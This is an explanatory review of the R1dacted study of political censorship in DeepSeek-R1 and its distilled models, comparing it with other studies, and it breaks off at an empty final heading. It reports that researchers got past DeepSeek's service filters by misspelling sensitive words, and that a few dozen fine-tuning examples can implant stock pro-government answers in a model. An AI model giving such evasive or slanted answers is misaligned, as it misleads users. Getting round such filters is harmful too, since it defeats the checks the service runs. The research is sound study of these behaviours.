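# The R1dacted study of political censorship in DeepSeek-R1 and its distilled models

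## What the study tested and how R1 censors its answers

R1dacted is a 2025 study of political censorship in DeepSeek-R1, a language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January of that year. R1 is a reasoning model, which means it writes out its working before it answers. DeepSeek offered it both as a chatbot, on a website and in an app, and as files that anyone could download and run. By 27 January the app was the most downloaded in Apple's App Store, and Fortune (2025) reported that people who used it or the website to ask about subjects that are sensitive in China, such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre, learned little. Users could not tell from the chats where the refusals came from, and they disagreed about it. DeepSeek might have been screening conversations on its own servers, in which case the downloadable files could be free of censorship. Or it might have trained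 the refusals into the model, in which case they would also occur when anyone ran the files, including in products that other companies built on R1.

To settle this, Ali Naseh, Harsh Chaudhari, Jaechul Roh, Mingshi Wu, Alina Oprea and Amir Houmansadr tested the released model on its own, without DeepSeek's website. They work at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, Northeastern University and GFW Report, a group that studies China's national internet filter, and they posted the paper in May 2025. It centers on 10,030 questions about China that R1 censors and other models answer. The paper still appears to be a preprint, since lead author Naseh's *Selected Publications* list gave no journal or conference for it in early 2026.

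### How DeepSeek trained R1

A language model consists of numbers called weights, which training adjusts until the model produces the text its developer wants. R1 has 671 billion weights, and DeepSeek published them, which makes R1 an "open weights" model. Anyone who downloads R1 gets whatever training put into the weights, but not any filter on DeepSeek's website.

Three kinds of training matter here. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer shows it example questions with the desired answers, and it learns to imitate them. In reinforcement learning the model writes its own answers, a scoring system rewards the better ones, and training makes answers of that sort more likely. Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, the company's own account of the model, give the order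 of events:

1. DeepSeek pretrained a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, on 14.8 trillion tokens (word fragments) of web pages and e-books, mostly in Chinese and English.
2. It fine-tuned that model on a few thousand worked examples whose reasoning had a conversational, first-person style.
3. It ran a first round of reinforcement learning, mainly on problems in mathematics, coding, science and logic, where fixed rules can check the answer.
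4. It fine-tuned again on about 800,000 examples. Some 600,000 were reasoning problems. The rest covered writing, factual questions, translation and similar tasks, and DeepSeek took part of them from the data it had used for DeepSeek-V3, its earlier general-purpose chat model.
5. It ran a second round of reinforcement learning, 1,700 steps long. Only in the last 400 steps did it add general requests, which two "reward models" scored, one for helpfulness and one for safety.

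A reward model is a network that a developer trains to grade responses. For the safety one, DeepSeek assembled 106,000 prompts with responses labelled "safe" or "unsafe" under guidelines that it has not published. The grades then feed into a simple comparison. R1 writes a group of responses to the same prompt (sixteen in the first round), and response *i*, with reward *r<sub>i</sub>*, gets the score

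*A<sub>i</sub>* = (*r<sub>i</sub>* − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Training makes responses with a positive score more likely and those with a negative score less likely. So if one response in the group dodges a question about Tiananmen while the others answer it, and the safety model rates the dodge higher, R1 learns to dodge the question.

Two details in the account by Guo and colleagues support this possibility. DeepSeek sorted each general prompt into either a helpfulness set or a safety set and applied only that set's reward, so an evasive reply to a "safety" prompt would not have lost reward for being unhelpful. The safety model also graded the reasoning along with the answer, and a response with no reasoning contains less that could be marked unsafe. Still, this explains R1's political behaviour only if the guidelines counted frank answers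 about Chinese politics as unsafe, and nobody outside DeepSeek knows whether they did. DeepSeek's published safety taxonomy has headings for discrimination, illegal acts, harmful behaviour and ethics, but none for politics.

The censorship may also have come from the second fine-tuning. Its data included answers without reasoning for simple queries such as "hello", so R1 learned then that some prompts need no reasoning. Stock political answers carried over from DeepSeek-V3's data could have taken the same form, though this is a guess based on the training recipe. R1dacted says only that the censorship likely results from "design choices during training or alignment".

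DeepSeek also used R1's outputs to fine-tune six much smaller models, a procedure called distillation. R1 is far too large for a home computer, so people who said they were running "R1" at home were usually running one of these distilled models. Results from testing a distilled model may not hold for R1 itself.

### Chinese rules and the filters around a service

Any company that offers a chatbot to the public in mainland China has legal reasons to censor it. The main regulation is the *Interim Measures for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service Management* (2023), which the Cyberspace Administration of China issued jointly with six other state bodies. Article 4 requires providers to uphold "core socialist values". It bars content that incites subversion of state power or the overthrow of the socialist system, harms the country's image, encourages separatism, or undermines national unity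 and social stability. It also contains more familiar prohibitions on terrorism, ethnic hatred and pornography. The measures took effect on 15 August 2023. They apply to services for the public in mainland China and exempt companies and research institutes that develop or use the technology without offering it to that public.

Technical standards add detail. One, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, covers more than 30 safety risks in training data and model output, and includes guidance on how to answer questions about China's political system and history. In a note on the finalised version, CSET's *National Standard of the People's Republic of China*, the translators were unsure how far its stricter parts could be enforced, because Chinese AI companies compete intensely and replace their models quickly.

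These rules explain why DeepSeek's chatbot would avoid Tiananmen, but not whether the avoidance comes from the model's training, a filter on the conversation, or both. A company could meet a duty about its public service in any of these ways.

DeepSeek filters its official service with what Guo and colleagues describe as a "risk control system". The system checks each user's query against a list of keywords. If there is a match, it sends the whole exchange to DeepSeek-V3 with eleven safety standards, and the service withdraws the response or keeps it depending on V3's verdict. One standard is that responses should comply with "relevant local policies, laws, and regulations". On DeepSeek's in-house safety test, which is not about politics, the system raised the share of rejected requests from 5.6% to 27.3% with no change to the underlying model.

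Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues measured such filters from the outside in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, a paper for the NDSS security symposium in February 2026. They tested five Chinese services: Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek, Doubao, Kimi and Qwen. They worked with three experts on Chinese information controls to write 80 sensitive queries, each in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese. In March 2025 they ran all 240 versions five times on every service, with web search switched on. They also decrypted the traffic between their browser and the company's servers, so they could see what the server sent as well as what the page displayed.

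A service can block a question before the model sees it, after a web search returns results, or while the model is writing its answer. DeepSeek did all three, blocking 88 of the 240 queries at least once. Of its blocks, 62% came at the output stage, when the server had often already sent most of the answer to the user's machine. "Who is the leader of China?" regularly set off DeepSeek's output filter because a correct answer contains the name Xi Jinping. In such cases, the model answers the question and a separate program removes the answer.

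The filters were also easy to bypass. Ablove and colleagues got every blocked query through by misspelling sensitive words or asking the model to use substitutes for them. DeepSeek's page showed no warning when it rejected a question at the input stage, so users could distinguish this from a refusal by the model only by inspecting the network traffic. The DeepSeek service they tested was running V3, so their counts describe the company's filtering and are weak evidence about R1.

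R1dacted reports the same gap in another company's product. Alibaba's reasoning model QwQ-32B refused almost none of the study's prompts when run locally, but it was much stricter on its official website. The paper gives no figures for the website and describes the extra layer as a black box. Still, the observation is a good reason to distrust any verdict on a model's weights that is based on its chatbot, since QwQ-32B would look heavily censored if judged by its website.

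### Local and global censorship

R1dacted distinguishes political censorship from the refusals that nearly every commercial model gives. It calls a refusal "global" when R1 and the comparison models share it, as with a request for instructions to build a weapon. Censorship is "local" when R1 withholds an answer that the comparison models give, in line with DeepSeek's policies. The term doesn't refer to running a model on one's own machine, which the paper also covers.

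R1 does not answer a plain question about what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989. This is a clear case of local censorship, because the history is well documented and models from other developers answer the same question.

If someone asks how to make petrol bombs to throw at the police during a protest in Hong Kong, R1 might refuse because of the bombs, because of Hong Kong, or because of both. The comparison models would also refuse, so the refusal counts as global censorship under the study's definition, even if R1's refusal was politically motivated. This is probably the right choice for building a dataset, since it keeps ordinary safety refusals from inflating the result. But it means the test classifies refusals by what other models do, regardless of why R1 refuses. The part of the definition about the developer's policies is an inference from the pattern of answers, because DeepSeek's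 guidelines are not public.

The boundary between local and global censorship therefore depends on which models R1 is compared with. Adding a more cautious model to the panel would turn some of R1's local censorship into global censorship, and swapping in a more permissive one would do the reverse. For example, DeepSeek-V3 censors some of the same prompts as R1, so those prompts would not have counted as local if the panel had included V3.

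No set of comparison models is obviously neutral. Amed and Knockel (2025), in *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, warn that models trained on state-censored text are more likely to produce output that agrees with the state. They built a detector that distinguishes sanitised from unsanitised text with 91% accuracy, and they found evidence of censorship bias in every model they evaluated. If the comparison models share some of R1's slant, comparing them with R1 will miss the shared part. The R1dacted method is therefore good at finding where R1 differs from other models, but less good at measuring how much state influence its answers contain overall.

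R1dacted also claims that R1 is the first case of this kind of censorship in a model that people can run locally. Its own results for V3 cast some doubt on that claim, because DeepSeek released V3 with open weights in December 2024, a month before R1.

### Stock answers and refusals

R1 normally writes its reasoning between "think" tags and then gives its final answer. DeepSeek rewarded this format during training, and the reasoning can run to many paragraphs even on a routine question. On prompts that R1 censors, there is usually nothing between the tags. R1dacted sorts these responses into two types based on the answer that follows.

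In Type 1 censorship, the final answer is a stock paragraph that favours the Chinese government. In the paper's example, which concerns Taiwan, R1 skips the reasoning and recites the official position that Taiwan is part of China, in the style of a government statement. A reader may not recognise this as censorship because the reply is fluent, confident and on topic, even though it does not address the question. Type 1 is much more common than the other type.

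In Type 2, R1 also skips the reasoning but openly declines to answer. In the example, about Tiananmen Square, it briefly apologizes, says it cannot answer, and describes itself as an assistant that gives "helpful and harmless responses". Ablove and colleagues recorded the same wording 36 times from DeepSeek's hosted service, after excluding everything the filters blocked. One query that produced it was about the Great Leap Forward, the 1958–1962 campaign that led to a mass famine. The model generated this wording itself, but not consistently. Across all the services, a query that drew a trained refusal did so in about three out of five runs on average. The hosted chatbot therefore used both trained refusals and filters.

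Neither type covers an answer that addresses the question but gets it wrong in the government's favour. R1dacted used a model to classify responses, with instructions to count formulaic non-answers and explicit refusals as censored, but not partial answers or factual errors. Ablove and colleagues asked Alibaba's Qwen in Chinese why Qin Gang, the former foreign minister, had lost his post. Four times out of five, Qwen cited the reports of an extramarital affair. The other time, it replied that he had not been dismissed and that the change was a normal rotation of officials. Because that reply answers the question specifically, it could well be classed as a factual error under the R1dacted rules and not counted as censored.

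## How the prompts were collected and what R1 did with them

A list of questions that R1 censors already existed when the R1dacted team built its own. Ian Webster, a co-founder of the AI-testing company Promptfoo, had compiled 1,360 prompts for *1,156 Questions Censored by DeepSeek* by writing seed questions on subjects such as Taiwanese independence and adding machine-generated ones. He sent the prompts to R1 through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models. R1 gave a canned reply with no reasoning to about 85% of them, which matches the 1,156 in the title.

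The R1dacted team rejected this list because o3-mini-high, a reasoning model from OpenAI, also refused about 83% of the 1,156 prompts. The study classifies those refusals as global, so only around 200 prompts could show anything specific to R1. The wording of the prompts likely explains many of o3-mini-high's refusals. One asks how to "bypass local media restrictions" to broadcast pro-independence messages in Taipei, and a cautious model may refuse to help with that regardless of how it was trained to discuss Taiwan. But R1 replied with the official line on Taiwan, so by discarding shared refusals the team also discarded some real cases of political censorship. The team then looked for plainer questions instead.

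### From deleted articles to 10,030 questions

The new set took six steps:

1. The team started from 1,965 Chinese-language articles in the archive of China Digital Times, a website that preserves material deleted from the Chinese internet, and drew up 96 sensitive categories and subcategories.
2. It searched two collections of posts, one from Reddit and one from Twitter, each with about 85 million entries, for keywords on those topics. It kept tweets of 5 to 90 tokens and Reddit posts of 5 to 300.
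3. OpenAI's GPT-4o threw out posts that were not about China, not in English, not questions, or not clearly worded. The team then removed duplicates and web links.
4. GPT-4o also wrote additional questions on the same topics.
5. The team put every question to o3-mini-high, GPT-4o and Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta, and dropped it if any of the three refused.
6. It put the remaining questions to R1 and kept only the ones that R1 censored.

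That left 10,030 questions, of which 45.1% came from Reddit, 44.6% from Twitter and 10.3% from GPT-4o. International affairs involving China are the most common subject, Tiananmen is the most frequent historical event, and Xi Jinping is the most frequent person. These counts largely reflect what English-speaking social media users ask about, so they are a poor guide to which topics R1 avoids most. R1 answered 97.3% of the questions with a stock pro-government paragraph (Type 1) and openly refused the other 2.7%, about 270 questions (Type 2).

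### R1's own censorship rate

R1's censorship rate on this dataset is 100% because the team removed every question that R1 answered. The rates for o3-mini-high, GPT-4o and Llama-3-8B are close to zero because the team also removed questions that other models refused to answer. These rates therefore don't measure how often the models censor questions about China in general.

A second test gives a much better measure of how often R1 censors these topics, because its questions were not selected based on R1's responses. GPT-4.1 wrote 30 new questions for each of the 96 categories, 2,880 in all, with instructions to write what an ordinary user might ask. R1 censored all 30 questions in 66 categories and more than 90% in 86. The lowest reported rates were for the Great Leap Forward (66.67%), smog and the case of Lei Yang, who died in police custody in Beijing in 2016 (73.33%), and the Dalai Lama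 (76.67%). If those are the three lowest categories, R1's overall rate was between 96% and 98%.

This is the study's best estimate of how often R1 censors direct English questions on sensitive Chinese topics. It doesn't cover questions about China in general, since all 96 categories came from a list of sensitive subjects. The ranking of topics is rough because each has only 30 questions. R1's true censorship rate for the Great Leap Forward could be anywhere from about half to about four-fifths, and a category with a true rate of 90% would still show 100% about one time in 24.

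| Model | Questions | Share censored |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | 10,030 selected, English | 100% (by selection) |
| R1 | 2,880 unselected, English | 96–98% (calculated from the category counts) |
| R1 | 10,030 selected, Chinese | 99.57% |
| R1 | 10,030 selected, Korean | 81.34% |
| R1 | 10,030 selected, Farsi | 61.16% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 10,030 selected, English | 13.4% |
| QwQ-32B | 10,030 selected, English | 0.13% (clear refusals only) |

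### DeepSeek-V3 and QwQ-32B

DeepSeek-V3 censored 1,344 of the 10,030 questions, 1,296 with stock answers and 48 with refusals. Most of the refusals concerned Tiananmen. Selection also affects the comparison with R1, because a question that V3 censors and R1 answers could not have entered the dataset. But R1 censored nearly all of the unselected questions too, so correcting for selection would probably not reduce the difference between the models by much.

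DeepSeek trained R1 and V3 from the same base model, so both started with whatever that model had learned from Chinese web pages. V3 still gave uncensored answers to more than 8,600 questions that R1 would not answer, which suggests that something in R1's later training caused the gap. The team ran V3 through Microsoft's Azure cloud with default settings, and a difference in how it ran the two models could explain part of the gap, but that difference would need a very large effect to explain all of it.

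Alibaba's QwQ-32B clearly refused 13 questions, again mostly about Tiananmen. In the example that R1dacted prints, the model had the information, since its reasoning includes the student protests, the martial law and the many deaths, but it then labels the topic sensitive and ends in a refusal. The count covers only clear refusals, so it may leave out slanted or formulaic answers, but it shows that a Chinese company could release a capable reasoning model that seldom refuses these questions.

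### Chinese, Korean and Farsi

For the language test, the team had GPT-4o translate all 10,030 questions into Chinese, Korean and Farsi, then gave the translations to R1. GPT-4.1 classified the responses. R1 censored far fewer of the Farsi questions than the Chinese ones. It gave about 270 open refusals in English, but only two in Chinese, none in Korean and about five in Farsi.

Part of any drop from the English censorship rate could come from how the team selected the questions. Suppose R1 censors a certain kind of question on 80% of attempts. If the team asks 1,000 such questions once each in English, R1 censors about 800, and those 800 enter the dataset with an English rate of 100%. If the team asked the same 800 again in English, R1 would censor about 640, or 80%. If language made no difference, R1 would also censor about 80% of the Farsi translations, and the results would show a 20-point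 drop caused entirely by selection.

Chance of this kind cannot alone explain the drop in Farsi, because it would have lowered the Chinese rate about as much. The Chinese translations were also a fresh attempt, and R1 censored 99.57% of them, 38 points more than in Farsi. Chance might still explain part of the drop if asking in Chinese makes R1 stricter, which would hide how unstable the English results were. But R1 censored 96% to 98% of unselected English questions, which suggests that it censors most such questions almost every time.

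R1dacted suggests that the pattern may follow how much attention DeepSeek gave each language in its censorship training. Translation or grading errors could also explain it. GPT-4o may have translated some questions into Farsi so badly that they no longer triggered the censorship. GPT-4.1 may have missed censored answers, since its instructions describe both the question and the answer as English and illustrate stock replies with English slogans such as "One-China principle". The paper does not mention translating R1's answers back into English. GPT-4.1 evidently recognised stock answers in Chinese, but official Chinese slogans are common in Chinese text and presumably much rarer in Farsi. A Farsi speaker could settle this by reading a few hundred of the responses.

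Other studies also find that the language of the prompt affects the answers, but they don't point to a simple rule. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) found that six of eight models that gave factual answers in English refused or slanted their answers when asked in Chinese. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025), which asked models about political figures from many countries, found that DeepSeek refused most often in Arabic. This counts against the idea that DeepSeek models are less restrictive outside Chinese and English, but it is weak evidence about censorship because some of the refusals only meant that the model did not know the person.

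### Summaries and translations

R1 behaved differently when asked to work on sensitive material supplied in the prompt. The team had GPT-4o translate the 1,965 deleted articles into English, then asked R1 either to summarise each one or to translate it into another language. It gave R1 the same tasks with 55 English Wikipedia pages on sensitive topics, and reports no evidence of censorship in either task.

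So a sensitive name in the prompt is not enough to trigger the stock answer. R1 seems to give it when asked a direct question, where it would have to supply the facts itself. If so, a company that uses R1 to summarise news would see far less censorship than one that uses it to answer questions. But the paper gives no figures for these tasks and does not describe comparing the outputs with the originals line by line. Without such a comparison, a refusal would still have been obvious, but a summary that left out the number of dead could have gone unnoticed.

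### Unreported settings

R1dacted gives the temperature (a setting that controls how random each word choice is) for QwQ-32B and the distilled models. It does not give the temperature for R1 itself, or state who hosted R1 or which chat template was used, although the template can affect whether a DeepSeek model reasons before it answers.

Where R1 is hosted can affect its answers because some services add a filter. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) tested R1 on 646 sensitive topics in Chinese through DeepSeek's own programming interface (API), which sometimes returned the error message "Content Exists Risk" instead of an answer. A filter like that would not generate a paragraph praising national unity, so it can't be the source of R1dacted's Type 1 answers, but it could still distort the smaller categories.

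Randomness affects borderline questions most. In tests of harmful requests, *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that outcomes flipped between runs for 7.8% of prompts at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1, and it recommends at least three attempts per prompt. R1dacted describes no repeat runs, which makes the label on any single question less certain but hardly threatens the main result. Webster used different prompts and a cruder test, which checked only whether the response contained any reasoning, and still found that R1 censored about 85% of them.

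### Pan and Xu's comparison of nine models

*Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026), the fullest independent check on DeepSeek's behaviour, reports a much lower rate. Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese models and five American ones. They drew the questions from Human Rights Watch reports, Wikipedia pages that the Chinese government had blocked, and events that Chinese censors had suppressed on social media. Nearly all have the form "Please tell me about" a person, law or event. For most models, they ran every question in 100 separate conversations, so a single unusual response has little effect on the results.

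When asked in Chinese, DeepSeek refused about 36% of the time, compared with 32% for Baidu's Ernie Bot, 60% for BaiChuan, 10% for ChatGLM and 0% to 2.8% for the American models. DeepSeek also had the highest share of "completely inaccurate" answers, around 22%, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. R1dacted would not count that answer as censored, because it is a factual error.

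Much of the gap between 36% and R1dacted's near-total rates comes from what each study counts. Pan and Xu identified refusals by keywords such as "sorry" and "I am unable", together with a limit of 100 characters. In 97% of its censored English answers, R1 gives a long recital of the official position. Such a recital, on Taiwan for example, contains no apology and runs well past the limit, so Pan and Xu would not have counted it as a refusal. They presumably classed some of these recitals as inaccurate answers and may have counted the rest as ordinary replies.

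The definitions do not fully explain the difference in refusal rates. R1 openly refused only two of R1dacted's 10,030 Chinese questions, while Pan and Xu's DeepSeek refused 36% of theirs. Pan and Xu list the model only as "DeepSeek", with the year 2025, and reached it through an API, so they may have tested V3, a different version of R1, or a service with extra restrictions. Neither figure should be taken as a correction of the other.

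Random variation is a poor explanation for Pan and Xu's result, because they measured nearly the same refusal rate at temperature 0 (36.483%) and at temperature 0.7 (36.469%). Some questions could still have changed from refused to answered and others from answered to refused, with little effect on the average. Pan and Xu also found that Chinese models refused least on historical events and on Chinese leaders and policies, which fits R1's lower rate on the Great Leap Forward.

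Pan and Xu's study has a control that R1dacted's topic test lacks. Thirty of its 145 questions concern subjects on which China allows public discussion or publicises an official account, such as the charity law or the life of Deng Xiaoping. The gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller on these questions. If the Chinese models were simply less capable, or had learned from poorer data, they should have done badly on these questions too. Every model refused more in Chinese than in English, as one would expect if censored Chinese training text played some part, but this difference was smaller than the one between Chinese and American models. Pan and Xu note that an observational study cannot prove that regulation caused the refusals, but the control makes deliberate restriction by the companies the more convincing explanation.

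### Separating censorship from safety within one model

R1dacted relies on other models to decide whether a refusal is political. In *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025) tried changing the prompt instead. They assembled 3,600 politically sensitive prompts. Half came from censored tweets, and half were Webster's prompts, which R1dacted rejected, adapted to six countries including China. GPT-4o extracted the topics from each prompt and placed them in the bland template "Can you answer questions about [topics]?"

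A request for a plan to regroup protesters after their leaders' arrest could look dangerous to a safety-trained model. A question about whether it can discuss protests should not. So Yadav and colleagues count a refusal of the bland version as censorship. With *R<sub>r</sub>* as the refusal rate on the original prompts and *R<sub>c</sub>* as the rate on the bland ones, they define

*S* = 1 − *R<sub>c</sub>* / *R<sub>r</sub>*,

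which is the proportional fall in refusals. For the model they call "DeepSeek R1", refusals fell from 25.83% to 11.82%, so *S* is about 54%. GPT-4o went from 37.4% to 7%, and Llama 3.3 70B from 32.5% to 0.94%. They conclude that DeepSeek R1 and Llama 3.1 8B actively censor.

Their list of model versions shows that their "DeepSeek R1" is the distilled Llama-70B model, so the result is not evidence for or against R1dacted's figures for R1. The conclusion about Llama 3.1 8B is even less reliable, because 87% of that model's responses to the bland prompts were irrelevant or nonsensical, and its 26.74% refusal rate is based on only the remaining 13%.

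The method also has a problem, because the template removes the potentially harmful request but leaves the political topic in place. Yadav and colleagues interpret the result inconsistently. Their introduction treats a fall in refusals as the sign of censorship, while their analysis uses the refusals that remain. The second reading makes more sense, because a model has little safety reason to refuse merely to discuss a topic. By that measure, the distilled model's 11.82% is the highest among the models that gave mostly usable answers. But the prompts cover many countries, and the overall rate doesn't show how many of the refusals have to do with China.

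*Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* took a more direct approach, keeping the topic fixed while making the wording gradually more provocative. It found that Chinese models refuse even the mildest factual question about Tiananmen, while Microsoft's Phi-4 refuses more as the wording gets stronger. R1's results on the balanced set resemble the Chinese models' pattern. R1 censored nearly all the questions in that set, though they were single sentences an ordinary user might ask and contained little that a safety policy would prohibit.

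## Whether the distilled models inherited the censorship

R1's censorship could have passed to DeepSeek's six distilled models, the versions that most people run at home. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) tested all six and found almost no censorship, but other researchers found a lot in four of the same models. Whether the distilled models inherited the censorship also helps show when R1 learned it, because they never went through the last stage of R1's training.

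### Conflicting measurements

DeepSeek made four of the distilled models from Alibaba's Qwen and two from Meta's Llama, ranging from 1.5B to 70B parameters. Naseh and colleagues gave each one all 10,030 questions that R1 censors, at DeepSeek's recommended temperature of 0.6. The 70B Llama model censored 0.15% of them, about 15 questions. The 32B Qwen model had the highest rate, at 0.30%. Empty reasoning, the usual sign of censorship in R1, almost disappeared. Even the 32B model combined it with a censored answer only about seven times. More often, a distilled model wrote something in its reasoning section and then refused or gave a stock answer. Most of these cases concerned Tiananmen.

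In *Steering the CensorShip*, Cyberey and Evans (2025) got very different results when they tested three of the Qwen-based models, also at temperature 0.6. They gave the models 1,455 politically sensitive prompts and, for comparison, 513 harmful requests and 500 harmless ones. They recorded how often a model left its reasoning empty and how often its answer contained a refusal phrase such as "Sorry, I cannot".

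| Distilled model | Naseh and colleagues: censored | Cyberey and Evans: empty reasoning | Cyberey and Evans: refusal phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 0.26% | 59.8% | 25.0% |
| Qwen 7B | 0.29% | 75.3% | 32.4% |
| Qwen 14B | 0.29% | not tested | not tested |
| Qwen 32B | 0.30% | 74.8% | 43.6% |
| Llama 8B | 0.25% | not tested | not tested |
| Llama 70B | 0.15% | not tested | not tested |

Depending on the model, 33% to 44% of responses to sensitive prompts had empty reasoning but no refusal phrase. Cyberey and Evans found that these answers often followed the Chinese government's position and tended to concern China's sovereignty. Refusals were more common for prompts about historical events and criticism of political leaders. R1's own answers about Taiwan and Tiananmen show the same split.

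Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) tested the distilled 70B Llama model in a third study, *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*. They collected topics that the model might refuse to discuss, then had it write six requests about each topic and gave it those requests as a user would. If it failed to write or answer at least half of them, they counted the topic as refused. The distilled model refused topics in every China-related category they compared, including Taiwan, human rights, protests and the COVID-19 pandemic. Llama-3.3-70B, the model DeepSeek started from, answered in all of these categories.

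This method identifies which topics a model refuses, but not how often it refuses ordinary questions, so it gives no percentage to compare with the other two studies. It does show that the 70B model has a pattern of refusal that its Llama parent lacks. Rager and colleagues also examined a sample with equal numbers of refusals and other responses. Reasoning was empty in 96% of the refusals, but also in roughly 64% of the other responses (calculated from their figures). Some of those were short answers to harmless questions, and others were longer answers that matched official Chinese positions. Empty reasoning is therefore not proof of censorship, and the 60% to 75% that Cyberey and Evans measured probably overstates how much their models censored.

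Yadav and colleagues had also found this 70B model refusing some bland political prompts, which makes R1dacted the outlier.

### Differences in prompts and definitions

The two larger studies used different prompts. Most of the prompts in Cyberey and Evans came from Webster's list, so the models may have refused some of them for ordinary safety reasons.

The comparison prompts are evidence against harmfulness as the main explanation for the refusals. If it were, the models should have refused openly harmful requests more often than sensitive prompts, but all three did the opposite. The 1.5B model refused 25.0% of the sensitive prompts and 6.6% of the harmful ones. Harmful requests also led to empty reasoning in only 2% to 5% of responses, about the same as harmless ones. When the 32B model refused harmful requests, only about one in ten refusals had empty reasoning, compared with 95% of its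 refusals of sensitive prompts.

The milder wording of R1dacted's questions is unlikely on its own to explain the distilled models' censorship rates below 0.5%. A small model might censor only the more provocative prompts, but R1 had censored every one of these questions. If the distilled models had learned the same behaviour, choosing questions this way should have raised their rates.

The studies also counted different things. Cyberey and Evans searched for refusal phrases, while R1dacted counted both refusals and stock answers. The broader definition should have given R1dacted the higher figures, but Cyberey and Evans found about 100 to 145 times as much refusal as R1dacted found censorship of any kind. Their phrase search could have counted a polite apology as a refusal, but it flagged no more than 2% of responses to harmless prompts, so such errors were probably rare.

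### The chat template

A difference in chat templates could explain most of the gap. A chat template is the fixed text and tags that software puts around a user's question before the model receives it. For R1-series models, the template may end before the opening "think" tag, right after it, or after the tag and a line break.

The line break matters because the first token after the tag largely determines whether the model reasons. According to Cyberey and Evans, the model closes the reasoning section at once if its response begins with a double line break, but goes on to reason if it begins with a single one. Their template ended at the tag, so the model could begin either way.

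DeepSeek had noticed that R1-series models sometimes skip reasoning, and warned in *Update README.md*, a note added to the instructions for downloading R1, that this could hurt performance. It advised users to make every response begin with the opening tag and a single line break. The note doesn't mention politics, but following it prevents the model from starting a censored answer in its usual way.

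After releasing the distilled models, DeepSeek changed their official template to insert the opening tag. In the public request *Update tokenizer_config.json*, erichartford asked Neural Magic, a company that publishes compressed copies of the models, to adopt the new template because the model otherwise "often skips thinking". Neural Magic replied that it had copied the model on release day and had missed the update. People who downloaded the same distilled model from different places could therefore get different templates, and perhaps different amounts of censorship.

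R1dacted does not state which template it used. It ran the distilled models locally, where the software normally applies the template that comes with the download. If that template included the line break, the models would have had little chance to skip reasoning. This could explain the low censorship rates only if reasoning usually leads to a real answer, as R1dacted found it does in R1 itself.

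R1dacted prints a distilled model's response to a question about Tiananmen and "virtual citizen credits". The reasoning section contains only DeepSeek's standard introduction of R1 as an AI assistant, and the answer is the same stock refusal that R1 gives. The printed text has a closing think tag but no opening one, which is consistent with the template having supplied the opening tag. The irrelevant introduction would also make sense if training had paired this refusal with empty reasoning and the template then forced the model to write something. But this is a single example, possibly edited for print, and it does not show whether the template included the line break.

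The template is still the most plausible explanation because it is the only one that accounts for the near absence of empty reasoning. Researchers could test it by giving the same distilled model the same questions with and without the line break, but none of these studies reports doing so.

If the explanation is right, R1dacted's comparison between R1 and its distilled models is misleading. R1 could evidently skip reasoning, since it did so on nearly every censored question, but the distilled models may not have been able to. Their low censorship rates would then describe their behavior under one template and would not show that they had failed to learn the censorship.

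### The Taiwan experiment

Naseh and colleagues found so little censorship in DeepSeek's distilled models that they tested whether distillation could transfer it at all. They fine-tuned separate copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small chat model from Alibaba, each on the same existing set of 1,000 reasoning examples plus between 0 and 30 of R1's censored answers to questions about Taiwan. They then asked each copy 200 other questions about Taiwan and used GPT-4.1 to judge whether the answers were censored.

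With 30 censored examples, about 3% of the training data, the model censored 191 of the 200 questions (95.5%). With ten censored examples, it censored 82%. Choosing those ten to cover different aspects of Taiwan raised the rate to 84.5%, but the difference is only five questions and could easily be chance.

The form of the answers mattered more. When the researchers replaced the ten stock answers with one fixed refusal sentence, the model censored 98.5% of the questions. They suggest that a fixed sentence is easier to memorise. This seems likely, since the model has to learn only when to produce it.

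The researchers also tested whether the added examples made the model worse at competition mathematics (AIME 2024), graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) and broader mathematics (MATH-500).

| Censored examples added | AIME 2024, solved out of 30 | GPQA Diamond | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no fine-tuning | 5 | 33.8% | 77.0% |
| 0 | 5 | 41.9% | 84.6% |
| 1 | 3 | 41.9% | 81.0% |
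| 2 | 6 | 46.0% | 80.0% |
| 5 | 7 | 46.0% | 82.2% |
| 10 | 6 | 44.9% | 81.0% |
| 20 | 5 | 43.0% | 82.8% |
| 30 | 6 | 43.4% | 81.2% |

AIME has only 30 problems, so its changes are noise. On MATH-500, every model trained on censored examples scored below the one trained without them, by 9 to 23 questions out of 500. The censored examples may have slightly reduced performance, but the gap did not grow as the researchers added more of them, and on GPQA the same models matched or beat the uncensored one. It is at least as likely that the uncensored model scored high on MATH-500 by chance. Either way, a developer who looked only at these benchmarks would have no reason to suspect that the model had learned to censor.

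The researchers also asked the models 200 questions about ten other sensitive Chinese topics. Models trained on more Taiwan examples censored more of these questions, though the effect was weaker than for Taiwan. They also answered biology, chemistry and physics questions without any reasoning more often. These answers were not necessarily wrong, but the models had partly learned to skip reasoning in general.

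The experiment shows that fine-tuning alone can teach this behaviour with very few examples, but not how many DeepSeek used. DeepSeek's training set was about 800 times larger, so the same 30 examples might have had much less effect there. All the trained models were also based on Qwen, which may already have tended to use official wording on Taiwan. Repeating the experiment with a Llama model would show how much that mattered.

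### Where the censorship entered R1's training

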